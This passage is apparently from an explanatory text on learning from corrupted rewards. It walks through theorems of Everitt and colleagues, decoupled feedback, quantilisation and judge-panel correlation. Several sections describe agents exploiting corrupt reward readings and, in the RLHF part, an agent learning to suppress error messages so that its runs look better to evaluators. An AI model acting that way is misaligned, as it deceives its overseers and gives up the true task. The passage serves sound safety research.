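Suppose there are only two options, A worth 1 and B worth 0, with the values swapped in the twin. An agent that picks A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p per step in the first world and p in the twin, so its worst case is max(p, 1 − p). This is 1 if the agent always picks the same option, and falls to ½, the theorem's lower bound, if it picks each option with equal probability.

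The proof implies that an agent that considers every world exactly as likely as its twin must expect the same true reward from every policy, random or not. The theorem does not imply that no agent can beat one that acts at random. In a world where the readings happen to be right, an agent that follows them easily beats a random one. Random actions are also not always the best protection against the worst case. If five of six actions lead to A and one leads to B, an agent that picks actions at random spends five sixths of its time in A. Its worst-case regret is 0.83 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that tosses a coin between A and B.

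If every corruption function is possible, the readings have no connection to the true reward, so nobody can learn it from them. A critic may therefore call the theorem trivial. Everitt and colleagues agree that it is unsurprising, but they value it as a reason for the designer to specify how R̂ relates to R.

The proof is more useful than the objection suggests, because it needs only one pair of twins. If a designer's class contains a world and its twin, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the difference between the best and worst totals in that world, even if the class contains nothing else. The designer can check for such pairs, and correction with known error rates rules them out. If the checker has error rates a and b in one world, successes and failures are swapped in its twin, so the rates there are 1 − b and 1 − a. Assuming a + b < 1 excludes the twin, because its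 rates then add up to more than 1. Wang and colleagues likewise see no conflict between their positive result and the theorem, since they restrict the noise.

A general preference for simple explanations counts very little against the twin. Its sensors must be wrong almost everywhere in just the right way, but describing them takes only one extra instruction, to invert everything. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats complete ignorance of the reward as equivalent to arbitrary corruption and finds a similar problem in learning from human behaviour. Any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans, and a preference for simplicity does not single out the right pair of reward function and planning account.

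### Limiting the corruption

Everitt and colleagues next restrict the class with a *limited corruption* assumption. Under this assumption, the designers guarantee that certain states are safe, so C_s(r) = r there, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The safe states might be those where the robot is back in the laboratory. If q is small, a world without corruption no longer has a twin in the class, because the twin would be corrupt in every state whose reward is not exactly ½.

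Limiting the size of each error instead would exclude the cases that matter. In the shower example, the error is as large as it can be.

They also assume an *easy environment*. The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, and it can stay in any state as long as it likes. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of ½ or more. This rules out worlds where the only good state is corrupt and has an observed reward of 0, which would give no agent a reason to settle there. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that few practical problems are this easy. Their next result is negative, so it is stronger for holding even in easy environments.

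### An agent that treats reward as evidence

An obvious remedy is to stop the agent from valuing the reading for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues define an agent that starts with a prior probability for each world in the class, updates these probabilities as readings come in, and maximises the *true* reward it expects. This agent treats a reading of 1 in the shower only as evidence about the shower's true reward. It would leave the shower if it came to believe that the reading there was corrupt.

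Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent can still do almost as badly as possible (Theorem 16). For n risky states and any limit q of at least 2, some class satisfies both assumptions and gives the agent a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step. An agent that simply maximises R̂ does equally badly. The conference version uses the total number of states instead of n, but the proof in the longer version uses the number of risky states.

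For six risky states, the regret is 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose the agent can jump to any of these states, and their readings are 1/6, 2/6, and so on up to 1. The safe states are all worth 1/6 and give no information about the risky ones. After visiting every state, the agent settles in the one it expects to be best, say the one that reads 1. But the same readings could come from a world where that state's true reward is 1/6 and the state that reads 1/6 has a true reward of 1. This world has only two corrupt states, and its true rewards are the same six numbers in a different order, so it meets every assumption. In that world, the agent earns 1/6 per step when it could have earned 1.

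An agent that doesn't take the readings at face value does no better. If it rejects the state with the top reading and prefers the one with a reading of 5/6, then in some other world in the class that state is worth 1/6 and the state with the lowest reading is worth 1. If it prefers the state with the lowest reading, the readings may all be correct, which would make that state the worst. Whichever state it prefers, the agent never gets evidence against its choice, because it learns about each state only from readings taken there.

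The theorem places a condition on the prior. For at least one world in the class, an agent that has seen a reading from every state must expect one state to have a strictly higher true reward than all the others. The argument relies on this single favourite, which would not exist if several states tied. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors satisfy the condition, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero when the class is not trivial. The exceptions include some very uniform priors.

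This is a worst-case result. The agent is still rational, because no other policy earns more true reward on average under the agent's own prior. If that prior makes the harmful swap very unlikely, the expected loss from it is small. But if the prior is wrong, further readings will not correct it, so the designer cannot rely on this kind of reasoning as a safeguard.

Part of the worst-case regret comes from choosing a state deterministically. An agent that picks one of the six states at random and stays there expects a reward of at least 3.5/6, or 0.58, per step under the easy-environment assumption, which halves the worst-case regret to 0.42. Quantilisation builds on this advantage of randomness, while decoupled feedback lets the agent check a state's reward from another state.

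### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A human evaluator can also give the same feedback for different true outcomes. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, and the designer fits a reward model to their choices and trains the agent to maximise it. Designers commonly assume that a person prefers a run with return G to one with return G′ with probability σ(β(G − G′)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β measures how consistently the person picks the better run. Because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, the designer can, with enough comparisons, recover every return up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

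This requires people to see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only some of what happened, for example a log file. They form beliefs about the rest and compare the returns they expect. If the designer ignores this partial view, the agent learns to maximise how good its runs look, called J_obs in the paper, instead of the true expected return J.

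In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. We use our own rewards, which are 2 for a successful installation, −1 for a failure that shows in the log, −2 for a hidden failure, and 0 for not trying. Installation succeeds half the time. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2.

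| What the agent does | True expected return | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.2 |

Training on this evaluator's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. Showing errors would look as good as hiding them only if the evaluator thought a hidden failure was at least 50% likely. In simulations of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

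An evaluator can also be too suspicious, and no single level of suspicion suits both examples. In the second, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on long, detailed messages, which the evaluator dislikes. An evaluator who suspects that a missing trace means the agent did nothing will push it towards the long messages, although installing without them would be better. One who is too trusting will let the agent skip the installation.

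Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a truly optimal policy. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the agent's runs, and E⁻ the average underestimate. In *deceptive inflation*, E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than under the optimal policy. In *overjustification*, E⁻ and J are both lower, so the agent gives up true reward to make a better impression. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the unwanted detail is an example of overjustification.

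Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose that a policy maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs. Then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower. The definition of deception here does not require intent. It would also cover an agent that began hiding errors by chance and kept doing so because evaluators responded well.

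A designer who knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation can take those beliefs into account, but may still be unable to learn the true reward. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, rewards of 2 for both lead to the same choices by the evaluator as rewards of 12 with suppression and −8 without, because both pairs average 2. An agent that learns the second pair will suppress errors.

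Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. Let the matrix B hold the evaluator's beliefs, so that B·G gives the returns they expect, and let Γ convert a reward for each state into returns for whole runs. Apart from a constant, the feedback leaves open every change to the returns that lies in

ker B ∩ im Γ.

The kernel, ker B, contains the changes to the return function that average out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. The image, im Γ, contains the changes that some reward function could produce. If the two share only the zero change, the feedback determines the returns, and small errors in B cause only small errors in what the designer infers. If they share other changes, some of the return functions compatible with the feedback can lead to a worse policy than ordinary training would.

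Noise in what the evaluator sees can be harmless, as it was for the checker with known error rates. If the noise is invertible and the evaluator reasons correctly about it, the evaluator's choices determine the returns, even when the designer does not know what the evaluator saw each time.

In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs. The algorithm found the best policy in three tests, whereas ordinary training had failed in all four. In the remaining test, the agent kept hiding errors because of the ambiguity. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the ambiguity was present there too.

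Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each run by a list of features that a person cares about, and each belief by how strongly the person thinks those features are present. They use features because nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states. Their motivating case is an early experiment in which some viewers believed a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A designer who knows about this mistake can attribute the viewers' good rating to grasping rather than to what the hand really did.

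Suppose the features are grasping the ball and knocking over a lamp. A viewer gives 3 to a video in which they believe the hand only grasped the ball, and 1 to a video in which they believe it did both. Grasping is then worth 3 and knocking over the lamp −2. If the hand in the first video actually touched neither object, that video's true return is 0. If the viewer had believed that both things happened in every video, the designer could have learned only the sum of the two values. This ambiguity disappears when the belief model is what Lang and Forré call *complete*, meaning that the viewer's beliefs about the videos span all the combinations of features that can occur.

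The designer does not need to know the person's exact features. A complete model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback compatible with the person's real beliefs. Lang and Forré call this *covering* the true model. A model covers the true one if a linear translation turns its features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

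## Adding feedback that checks each state from several others

In an ordinary CRMDP, the agent learns each state's reward only from readings taken in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*. The robot therefore can't check the shower's reading against readings from other rooms. To do so, it needs a way to learn about the shower's reward while it is somewhere else.

Suppose the owner sends ratings of all three rooms over a radio link, and the robot can receive them wherever it is. When the robot is in the shower, the short circuit turns every rating it receives into 1.

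| Where the robot is | Rating of the kitchen | Rating of the bathroom | Rating of the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bathroom | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the designer knows that at most one room corrupts the ratings, the robot can work out that the shower is the corrupt one. The ratings it receives in the kitchen and the bathroom agree, so if they were wrong, two rooms would be corrupt. The shower is therefore worth 0. With ordinary rewards, the robot would get only the diagonal of this table (0.9, 0.1 and 1), the same readings that earlier left it unable to choose safely between the kitchen and the shower.

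### Decoupled feedback and the observation graph

Everitt and colleagues define a *CRMDP with decoupled feedback* as a tuple

⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, R, {R̂_s}⟩.

The model has a separate observed reward function, R̂_s, for each state s. In state s, the agent sees a pair ⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩, where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂_s(s′) is the reward of s′ as observed from s. If the agent cannot learn about s′ from s, the reading is blank, written #. Corruption is any mismatch between a non-blank reading R̂_s(s′) and the true reward R(s′).

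An *observation graph* has an arrow from s to s′ whenever R̂_s(s′) is not blank. In the radio example, every room has an arrow to every room, including itself, which makes nine arrows. With ordinary rewards, each room has an arrow only to itself, which makes three.

The agent in this model does not choose which state it receives feedback about, whereas an agent in a CFMDP can choose by sending queries. Decoupled approval later applied the same idea to ratings of actions.

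The limited-corruption assumption still applies, but safe states must now give correct readings about every state, and at most q of the risky states may give any wrong readings. A state counts as corrupt if the agent receives wrong readings while in it, even if those readings are about other states. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for sensor faults, since the short circuit depends on where the robot is standing, not on which room the owner is rating. They expect other errors, such as a supervisor's bad judgement, to need different assumptions.

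Their smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt (q = 1). Each pair below lists the reward of s₁, then the reward of s₂.

| Feedback | Readings in s₁ | Readings in s₂ | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any pair of true rewards other than (0, 1) would mean that both states had given a wrong reading, which the limit of one corrupt state rules out. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could be (0, 0) if s₂ is corrupt, (1, 1) if s₁ is corrupt, or (0, 1) if neither is. The agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt.

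Two observers are enough here only because they agree. If the agent had read (0, 1) in s₁ and (0, 0) in s₂, it could not have told which reading of s₂'s reward was wrong. A designer who wants a guarantee before the agent starts needs more than two observers.

### How many observers are enough

Theorem 19 gives a sufficient number. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, and the corruption is limited as above. Suppose also that for every state s′, at least one of these holds:

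- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state;
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states.

Then some exploration policy learns the whole true reward function R in a finite expected number of steps.

The proof has two cases. If the agent observes s′ from a safe state, the reading is correct, however many other states are corrupt. If it observes s′ from more than 2q states, at most q of the readings are wrong, so at least q + 1 are correct. The correct readings all equal R(s′), so a majority vote returns R(s′). In both cases, the agent can collect all the readings in finite time by a random walk.

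For example, suppose at most two rooms are corrupt (q = 2) and the robot gets readings of the shower's reward from five rooms. If three readings are 0 and two are 1, the true reward must be 0, because a true reward of 1 would require three corrupt rooms. With only four rooms, the readings could be 0, 0, 1 and 1. Either reward would then require two corrupt rooms, which is within the limit, so the robot can't determine the true reward, even by revisiting the rooms.

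Four observers are sometimes enough. If the two corrupt rooms give different wrong values, say 1 and 0.5, then only 0 is reported twice, and any other true value would require at least three corrupt rooms. In general, a value that q + 1 observers report must be correct. Having more than 2q observers guarantees that at least q + 1 of them report the same value.

The agent can also break a tie by finding that one of the observers is wrong about another state. Suppose one of the two rooms that gave the shower a 1 also gives the kitchen a 0.5, while a safe state gives the kitchen 0.9. That room is corrupt, so the robot can discard its readings. At most one of the three remaining observers is corrupt, so their readings of 0, 0 and 1 show that the shower's true reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues mention that excluding corrupt states step by step in this way would allow a slightly weaker condition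 than the one in the theorem.

Control theorists found the same threshold for machines whose sensors are under attack. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), a noiseless system's state can be recovered exactly despite k attacked sensors if and only if the readings would still determine the state after any 2k sensors were removed. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) states that recovery is impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors, as with two of four rooms.

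All this depends on the designer's value of q. If three of the five rooms are actually corrupt and give the same wrong value, the vote returns that value and the robot has no way to detect the error.

### How long the exploration might take

The proof of Theorem 19 bounds the expected exploration time by

4D|A|^(2D)|S|³,

where D, the *diameter*, is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route.

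Some policy reaches a given state s within D steps on average, so at least half the time it gets there within 2D steps. An agent that acts at random makes the same 2D choices as this policy with probability 1/|A|^(2D). Each block of 2D steps therefore reaches s with probability at least 1/(2|A|^(2D)), so the expected time to reach s is at most 4D|A|^(2D). Each visit to s gives feedback on a random state, so the agent needs |S| visits on average to get feedback on a particular s′. Multiplying the time per visit by these |S| visits and by the |S|² pairs of states to cover gives the bound.

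The three-room house has |S| = 3, |A| = 3 (left, right and stay) and D = 2, so the bound is 4 × 2 × 3⁴ × 3³ = 17,496 steps. A robot that knows the floor plan and waits in each room until it has received feedback about all three would need fewer than 20 steps on average. For an open five-by-five grid with five actions, D is 8 and the bound is about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, or roughly 2,400 years at a million steps per second.

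The theorem thus guarantees that learning finishes, but the bound is almost no guide to how fast a sensible agent would learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) studies efficiency in a related setting, where each step can also give the agent samples of rewards and transitions for other states and actions. Its bounds depend on the structure of the graph, but a designer cannot simply apply them to corrupt readings because the samples in that setting are uncorrupted.

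Theorem 20 turns learnability into a result about regret. It concerns the agent of Theorem 16, which treats readings as evidence and could lose nearly 1 per step with ordinary rewards. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, its average regret disappears:

lim (1/t) Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) = 0 as t → ∞.

To prove this, Everitt and colleagues construct a second agent that explores until it knows R and then runs UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning an unknown environment. Exploration adds a finite amount of regret, and after that regret grows at most in proportion to √(t log t), so regret per step approaches zero. The evidence-weighing agent maximises expected true reward under its prior, so it cannot do worse than the second agent on average over that prior. If it lost a constant amount per step in some world, its average regret would eventually exceed the second agent's, because the prior gives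 every world in the class a positive probability.

This guarantee also takes effect slowly. The robot can lose at most 1 per step, but with the constant that Everitt and colleagues give for UCRL2, the bound for the three-room house stays above that for nearly three million steps.

### Which kinds of feedback meet the condition

Ordinary rewards meet the condition only when there is no corruption to correct, because each state is observed only from itself. One observer is more than 2q only if q = 0, and for any larger q every state has to be safe.

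*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game, CIRL, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function at the start. The robot infers it from the human's actions. If the owner turns left in the hall, whatever lies to the left is probably worth more to her than whatever lies to the right. An action therefore gives information about states other than the current one, but mostly about those within a few steps, so many states may be observed from too few others.

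Researchers have disagreed about whether a CIRL agent is vulnerable to corruption. Some argue that it has no incentive to corrupt data it uses only as evidence. Others reply that, like an ordinary agent, it still depends on a signal that can be wrong. The original definition of CIRL avoids the problem by assuming that the robot sees every human action correctly. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and construct a case where the agent fails.

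Their example, moved to the house, has two rooms, the kitchen and the bathroom. The robot can drive to either room or wait. If it waits in the bathroom, the owner presses "go" or "stay" on an unreliable remote control. In the kitchen the remote has no effect. Whenever the robot is in the bathroom, it reads the owner's press as "stay". It considers two explanations:

| Explanation | Room the owner prefers | Button she presses | What the remote does |
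|---|---|---|---|
| The robot misreads the button | Kitchen | Go | "Go" works half the time |
| The robot reads it correctly | Bathroom | Stay | "Stay" works half the time |

Both explanations predict that the robot will read "stay" every time and end up in the kitchen half the time, so it can't tell them apart however long it waits. If the robot considers a correct reading more likely, it concludes that the owner prefers the bathroom, so it drives there and stays. If the first explanation is true, the robot then has the highest possible regret. This can happen because all the evidence about both rooms comes from the bathroom. In the observation graph, each room therefore has only one observer, while Theorem 19 would require either a safe observer or at least three observers.

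The example is more contrived than a short-circuited reward sensor, and Everitt and colleagues accept that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones. The owner could also help by teaching deliberately. In a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a person who took the best route with one who chose a route to inform the robot. The robot learned little from the best route except where the highest reward was. The instructive route passed through several rewarding areas and gave the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function. Such lessons would add arrows to the observation graph, but a robot that misreads the owner in most rooms would misread the lessons too.

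Stories let an agent check a state from more places. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes Quixote, a Georgia Tech system by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison that learns acceptable sequences of events from stories. The robot can hear a story about the shower in any room where it can hear stories, so a state may easily have more than 2q observers. An agent might still find a place where it hears only stories favorable to itself, but stories it heard elsewhere would contradict them.

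Occasional careful evaluation by a person can meet the other half of the condition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes and learns which readily available signals predict it. If the evaluation takes place in the laboratory, which is a safe state, one reading per state is enough. The robot can then check its shower readings against the evaluator's verdict on the shower. But an evaluator who judges from an incomplete log can still give a wrong verdict, even though the robot receives it without corruption.

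Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluation can solve the problem of faulty sensors under fairly realistic assumptions, while ordinary rewards and CIRL probably cannot solve it completely. They recommend combining several sources, just as people learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

### When the observers share a fault

Suppose the owner wrongly believes that bleach is good for the kitchen's wooden floor. She praises the robot for using it, whichever room it is in when it receives her rating, so all the readings agree and are wrong. The theorem still holds, but its assumption fails because every room now delivers a wrong reading and all of them count toward q. Decoupled feedback helps with errors that depend on where the agent receives a signal, but it doesn't protect against an error that is the same everywhere, such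 as a badly chosen score in a boat race.

If every state may be corrupt, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to decoupled feedback too.

Theorem 19 requires a limit on how many observers fail at once. It does not require them to fail independently, but shared faults make the limit hard to justify. Suppose five observers are each wrong 10% of the time about a question with two answers. If their errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. If they always err together, it is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single observer.

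Language models that act as judges are a practical case, since their verdicts often serve as training rewards. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Their panel of ten had ρ = 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three newer models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the panel of three was worth about 1.4.

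This effective number summarises the average overlap, but the theorem requires a limit for every state. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examines individual questions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were compared with the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. For those 51, q equals the number of observers, so no rule for counting votes can help.

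A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Diversity helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier models, the panel's effective size rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of the three best models alone. A designer also cannot rely on agreement statistics to find the fault. In one test, the researchers reversed the reference answers so that a biased subgroup of judges was wrong more often. The panel's majority decisions became less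 reliable, but the usual calculation from its votes gave an effective size of 6.0 instead of 3.4, which made the panel look more independent.

Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend a set of about 100 examples with trusted answers, which serves the same purpose as a safe state. With it, the designer can measure the judges' shared errors directly and choose a voting rule before using the panel on new data. Choosing the rule this way produced small and inconsistent gains, and on each of eight sets of factual questions the method selected a simple majority vote. Trusted answers are more useful for estimating the panel's reliability than for correcting its verdicts.

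### Whether language models use a trusted reading

Theorem 20 assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from its data. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested whether language models do this when a single trusted reading settles the question.

The models saw the history of a game with two options, one of which paid a point each round. A reporter announced the results, truthfully for the first four rounds. After that, the payouts might have swapped, the reporter might have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither might have happened. A swap with an honest reporter produces the same history as no swap with a lying one, and the other two cases also match each other. Nik Khah then added a *verified record*, which gave the real result of one round next to the reporter's version. The rules stated that a reporter who starts lying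 never stops, so if the two results agree, the reporter is honest.

There were 64 such games, each worded in four ways, from a terse log to sports commentary. The models had to answer with one letter, without written reasoning. Nik Khah checked which of the two permitted letters each model gave the higher probability.

| Model | Lying reporter caught | Honest reporter called a liar, nothing changed | Honest reporter called a liar, payouts swapped |
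|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 26% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |

The middle column has the most surprising result. In those games the reports never changed and the record confirmed them, yet the largest model still called the reporter a liar 38% of the time. The same model answered all of these questions correctly when the prompt stated what had happened, so it could understand the task.

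Nik Khah discounts several of these figures. Rules fixed before the main runs required at least 90% accuracy when the prompt stated the answer, and disqualified any result where a model did better with the record alone than with both the record and the stated answer. The rules did not specify whether they applied to a model's average or to each situation. All three models pass on average. If the rules apply to each situation, they exclude the 58% and the 48%, because those models scored only 89% and 74% with the answer stated. They also exclude Llama's 26%, because Llama scored 74% with the record alone and 71% with both. The 38% and both figures for the 32B model still count.

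All three are older open-weight models. Current models may do better, and these three might too if they could reason in writing before answering. The results come from a single set of 64 games, apart from a second set that Nik Khah used to separate two possible causes of the errors.

Those causes were unrelated to the reporter's honesty. The Qwen models cleared an honest reporter 24 to 35 percentage points less often when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's accuracy fell by 22 to 32 points depending on which letter stood for "honest". Neither detail much affected how well the models caught liars.

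A correct verdict did not always lead to a correct choice either. Each history ended with a new pair of options, and in a separate prompt Nik Khah asked which of the two was the winning one. If the reporter is lying, the correct answer is the option reported as losing. In games where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they still chose wrongly more than 80% of the time, picking the option reported as winning.

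## Limiting the damage when rewards cannot be checked

Many agents learn from observed rewards alone, with no trusted readings and no second view of any state. Designers often choose them because they are much easier to build than agents that learn from stories or careful evaluations. The designer cannot expect such an agent to learn R, but can still limit how much true reward it loses, given some assumption about the corruption. Quantilisation works if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Spike detection looks for readings that jump where the true reward should change gradually. A corruption budget assumes a cap on total corruption, and the agent's losses then grow with that total.

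### Choosing at random among good states

The evidence-weighing agent of Theorem 16 failed because it settled in a single favourite state, which could be corrupt. *Quantilisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, replaces the favourite with a random choice. The δ-quantilising agent has a threshold δ below 1. It wanders at random until it has visited every state, and then lists the states with a reading of at least δ:

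S^δ = {s : R̂(s) ≥ δ}.

It picks one state from this list, each with equal probability, goes there and stays.

Suppose at most one of 1,000 states is corrupt and the designer sets δ to 0.97. Under the easy-environment assumption, at least 30 states have a true reward of 0.97 or more. The agent then has at most a 1 in 30 chance of picking the corrupt state. If it picks any other state, it earns at least 0.97 per step, so its expected true reward is at least about 0.94 per step.

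In general, at most q states on the list are corrupt. In the worst case those are worth 0 and the rest exactly δ, so the long-run regret per step is at most

1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|).

If no states are known to be safe, the easy-environment assumption provides at least (1 − δ)|S| states worth δ or more, and the bound becomes

1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

A corrupt state that reads too low drops off the list, but it then cannot mislead the agent, and the bound still holds. Raising δ makes the clean states on the list more valuable but shortens the list, so a corrupt pick becomes more likely. The best balance is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives Theorem 23: the regret per step is at most

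1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

| Share of corrupt states | Threshold δ | Highest chance of settling in a corrupt state | Bound on regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.36 |

These bounds are averages over the agent's one random choice. With 4% of states corrupt, an agent might have a one in five chance of spending the rest of its run in a corrupt state. The bound also rises quickly as corruption becomes more common. With two of six states corrupt, as in the example for Theorem 16, it is 0.82, hardly better than the 0.83 that the evidence-weighing agent can lose.

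Random choice helps because corruption tends to occur where it will mislead the agent. The shower has the top reading because it is corrupt, so an agent that maximises R̂ goes straight there. If every state on the list were equally likely to be corrupt, the one with the top reading would be as good a choice as any. Everitt and colleagues compare the situation with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few orderings. Shuffling the input first protects against someone who deliberately supplies a slow ordering.

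Ordinary exploration is also random, but it offers much less protection than the quantiliser, which randomises over states rather than actions. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action it values most, but takes a random one with probability ε. A *softmax* agent can take any action, but is more likely to take those it values more.

Suppose that one of 100 actions leads to a clean state with a reward of 0.9, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The ε-greedy and softmax agents both favour the 99 actions, so they do no better than an agent acting at random. They reach the clean state at most one time in 100 on average and lose at least 0.89 per step. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.9 or less picks each of the two states with probability ½ and loses 0.45 per step on average.

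### When the agent cannot stay in one state

Few agents can earn much reward by staying in one state, so an obvious extension is to choose at random among whole policies with a high observed reward. This fails if many of those policies lead to the same corrupt state. For example, a robot could have a thousand such policies that all collect their reward in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues therefore make sure the policies on the list get their reward from different states. They define a state's contribution to a policy as its reward reading multiplied by the fraction of time the policy spends there. A set of m states *supports* a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/m. For example, a robot tours four rooms and spends a quarter of its time in each. The reward reading is 1 in two rooms and 0 in the other two. The two rewarding rooms contribute 1/4 each, so they support the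 policy at δ = 1/2.

The general quantiliser gathers as many states as it can into supporting sets that do not overlap. It picks one of these states at random and follows the policy that the state's set supports. This favours policies that get their reward from many places, which are very unlikely to all be corrupt.

The regret bound is again 1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|), where S^δ now contains all the states in the supporting sets. It assumes that the fraction of time a policy spends in each state does not depend on where it starts. The bound is usually weak, because δ cannot exceed the policy's average observed reward. If a robot spends nine steps in ten travelling between rewarding rooms, δ is at most 0.1 and the bound is at least 0.9, even with no corruption. If no policy could earn more than 0.1 per step in that environment, regret could not exceed 0.1 either, and the bound would be useless. Everitt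 and colleagues still consider the bound a significant improvement, because it prevents the regret from approaching 1, as the loss in Theorem 16 does when the number of risky states grows.

The general agent is also impractical, as they acknowledge, because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy. A grid with 25 tiles and five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies, not counting those that act randomly.

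They speculate that quantilisation could still help in the boat race. Circling scored only about 20% more than racing, so a threshold about a sixth below the top score would let ordinary races onto the list. Whether the agent would then usually race depends on how much of the list lies outside the lagoon.

### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser on a five-by-five grid where the agent can stay on any tile. One corrupt tile reads 1 but is worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9, and the other tiles are worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The Q-learning agent explored with ε = 0.1. These are the average true rewards per step:

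| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile and observed a reward of about 0.92 in all three grids. With four goal tiles, the quantilisers observed about the same reward but earned far more true reward. Their results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39), as expected if each run ends on either a goal tile or the corrupt one.

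One corrupt tile in 25 is 4%, so the theorem gives a recommended threshold of δ = 0.8 and guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.64 if its assumptions hold. With one goal tile, the agent using that threshold earned 0.05. The grid violates the part of the easy-environment assumption that requires high rewards to be common. At δ = 0.8, at least five of the 25 tiles must be worth 0.8 or more, so even the grid with four goal tiles has one too few.

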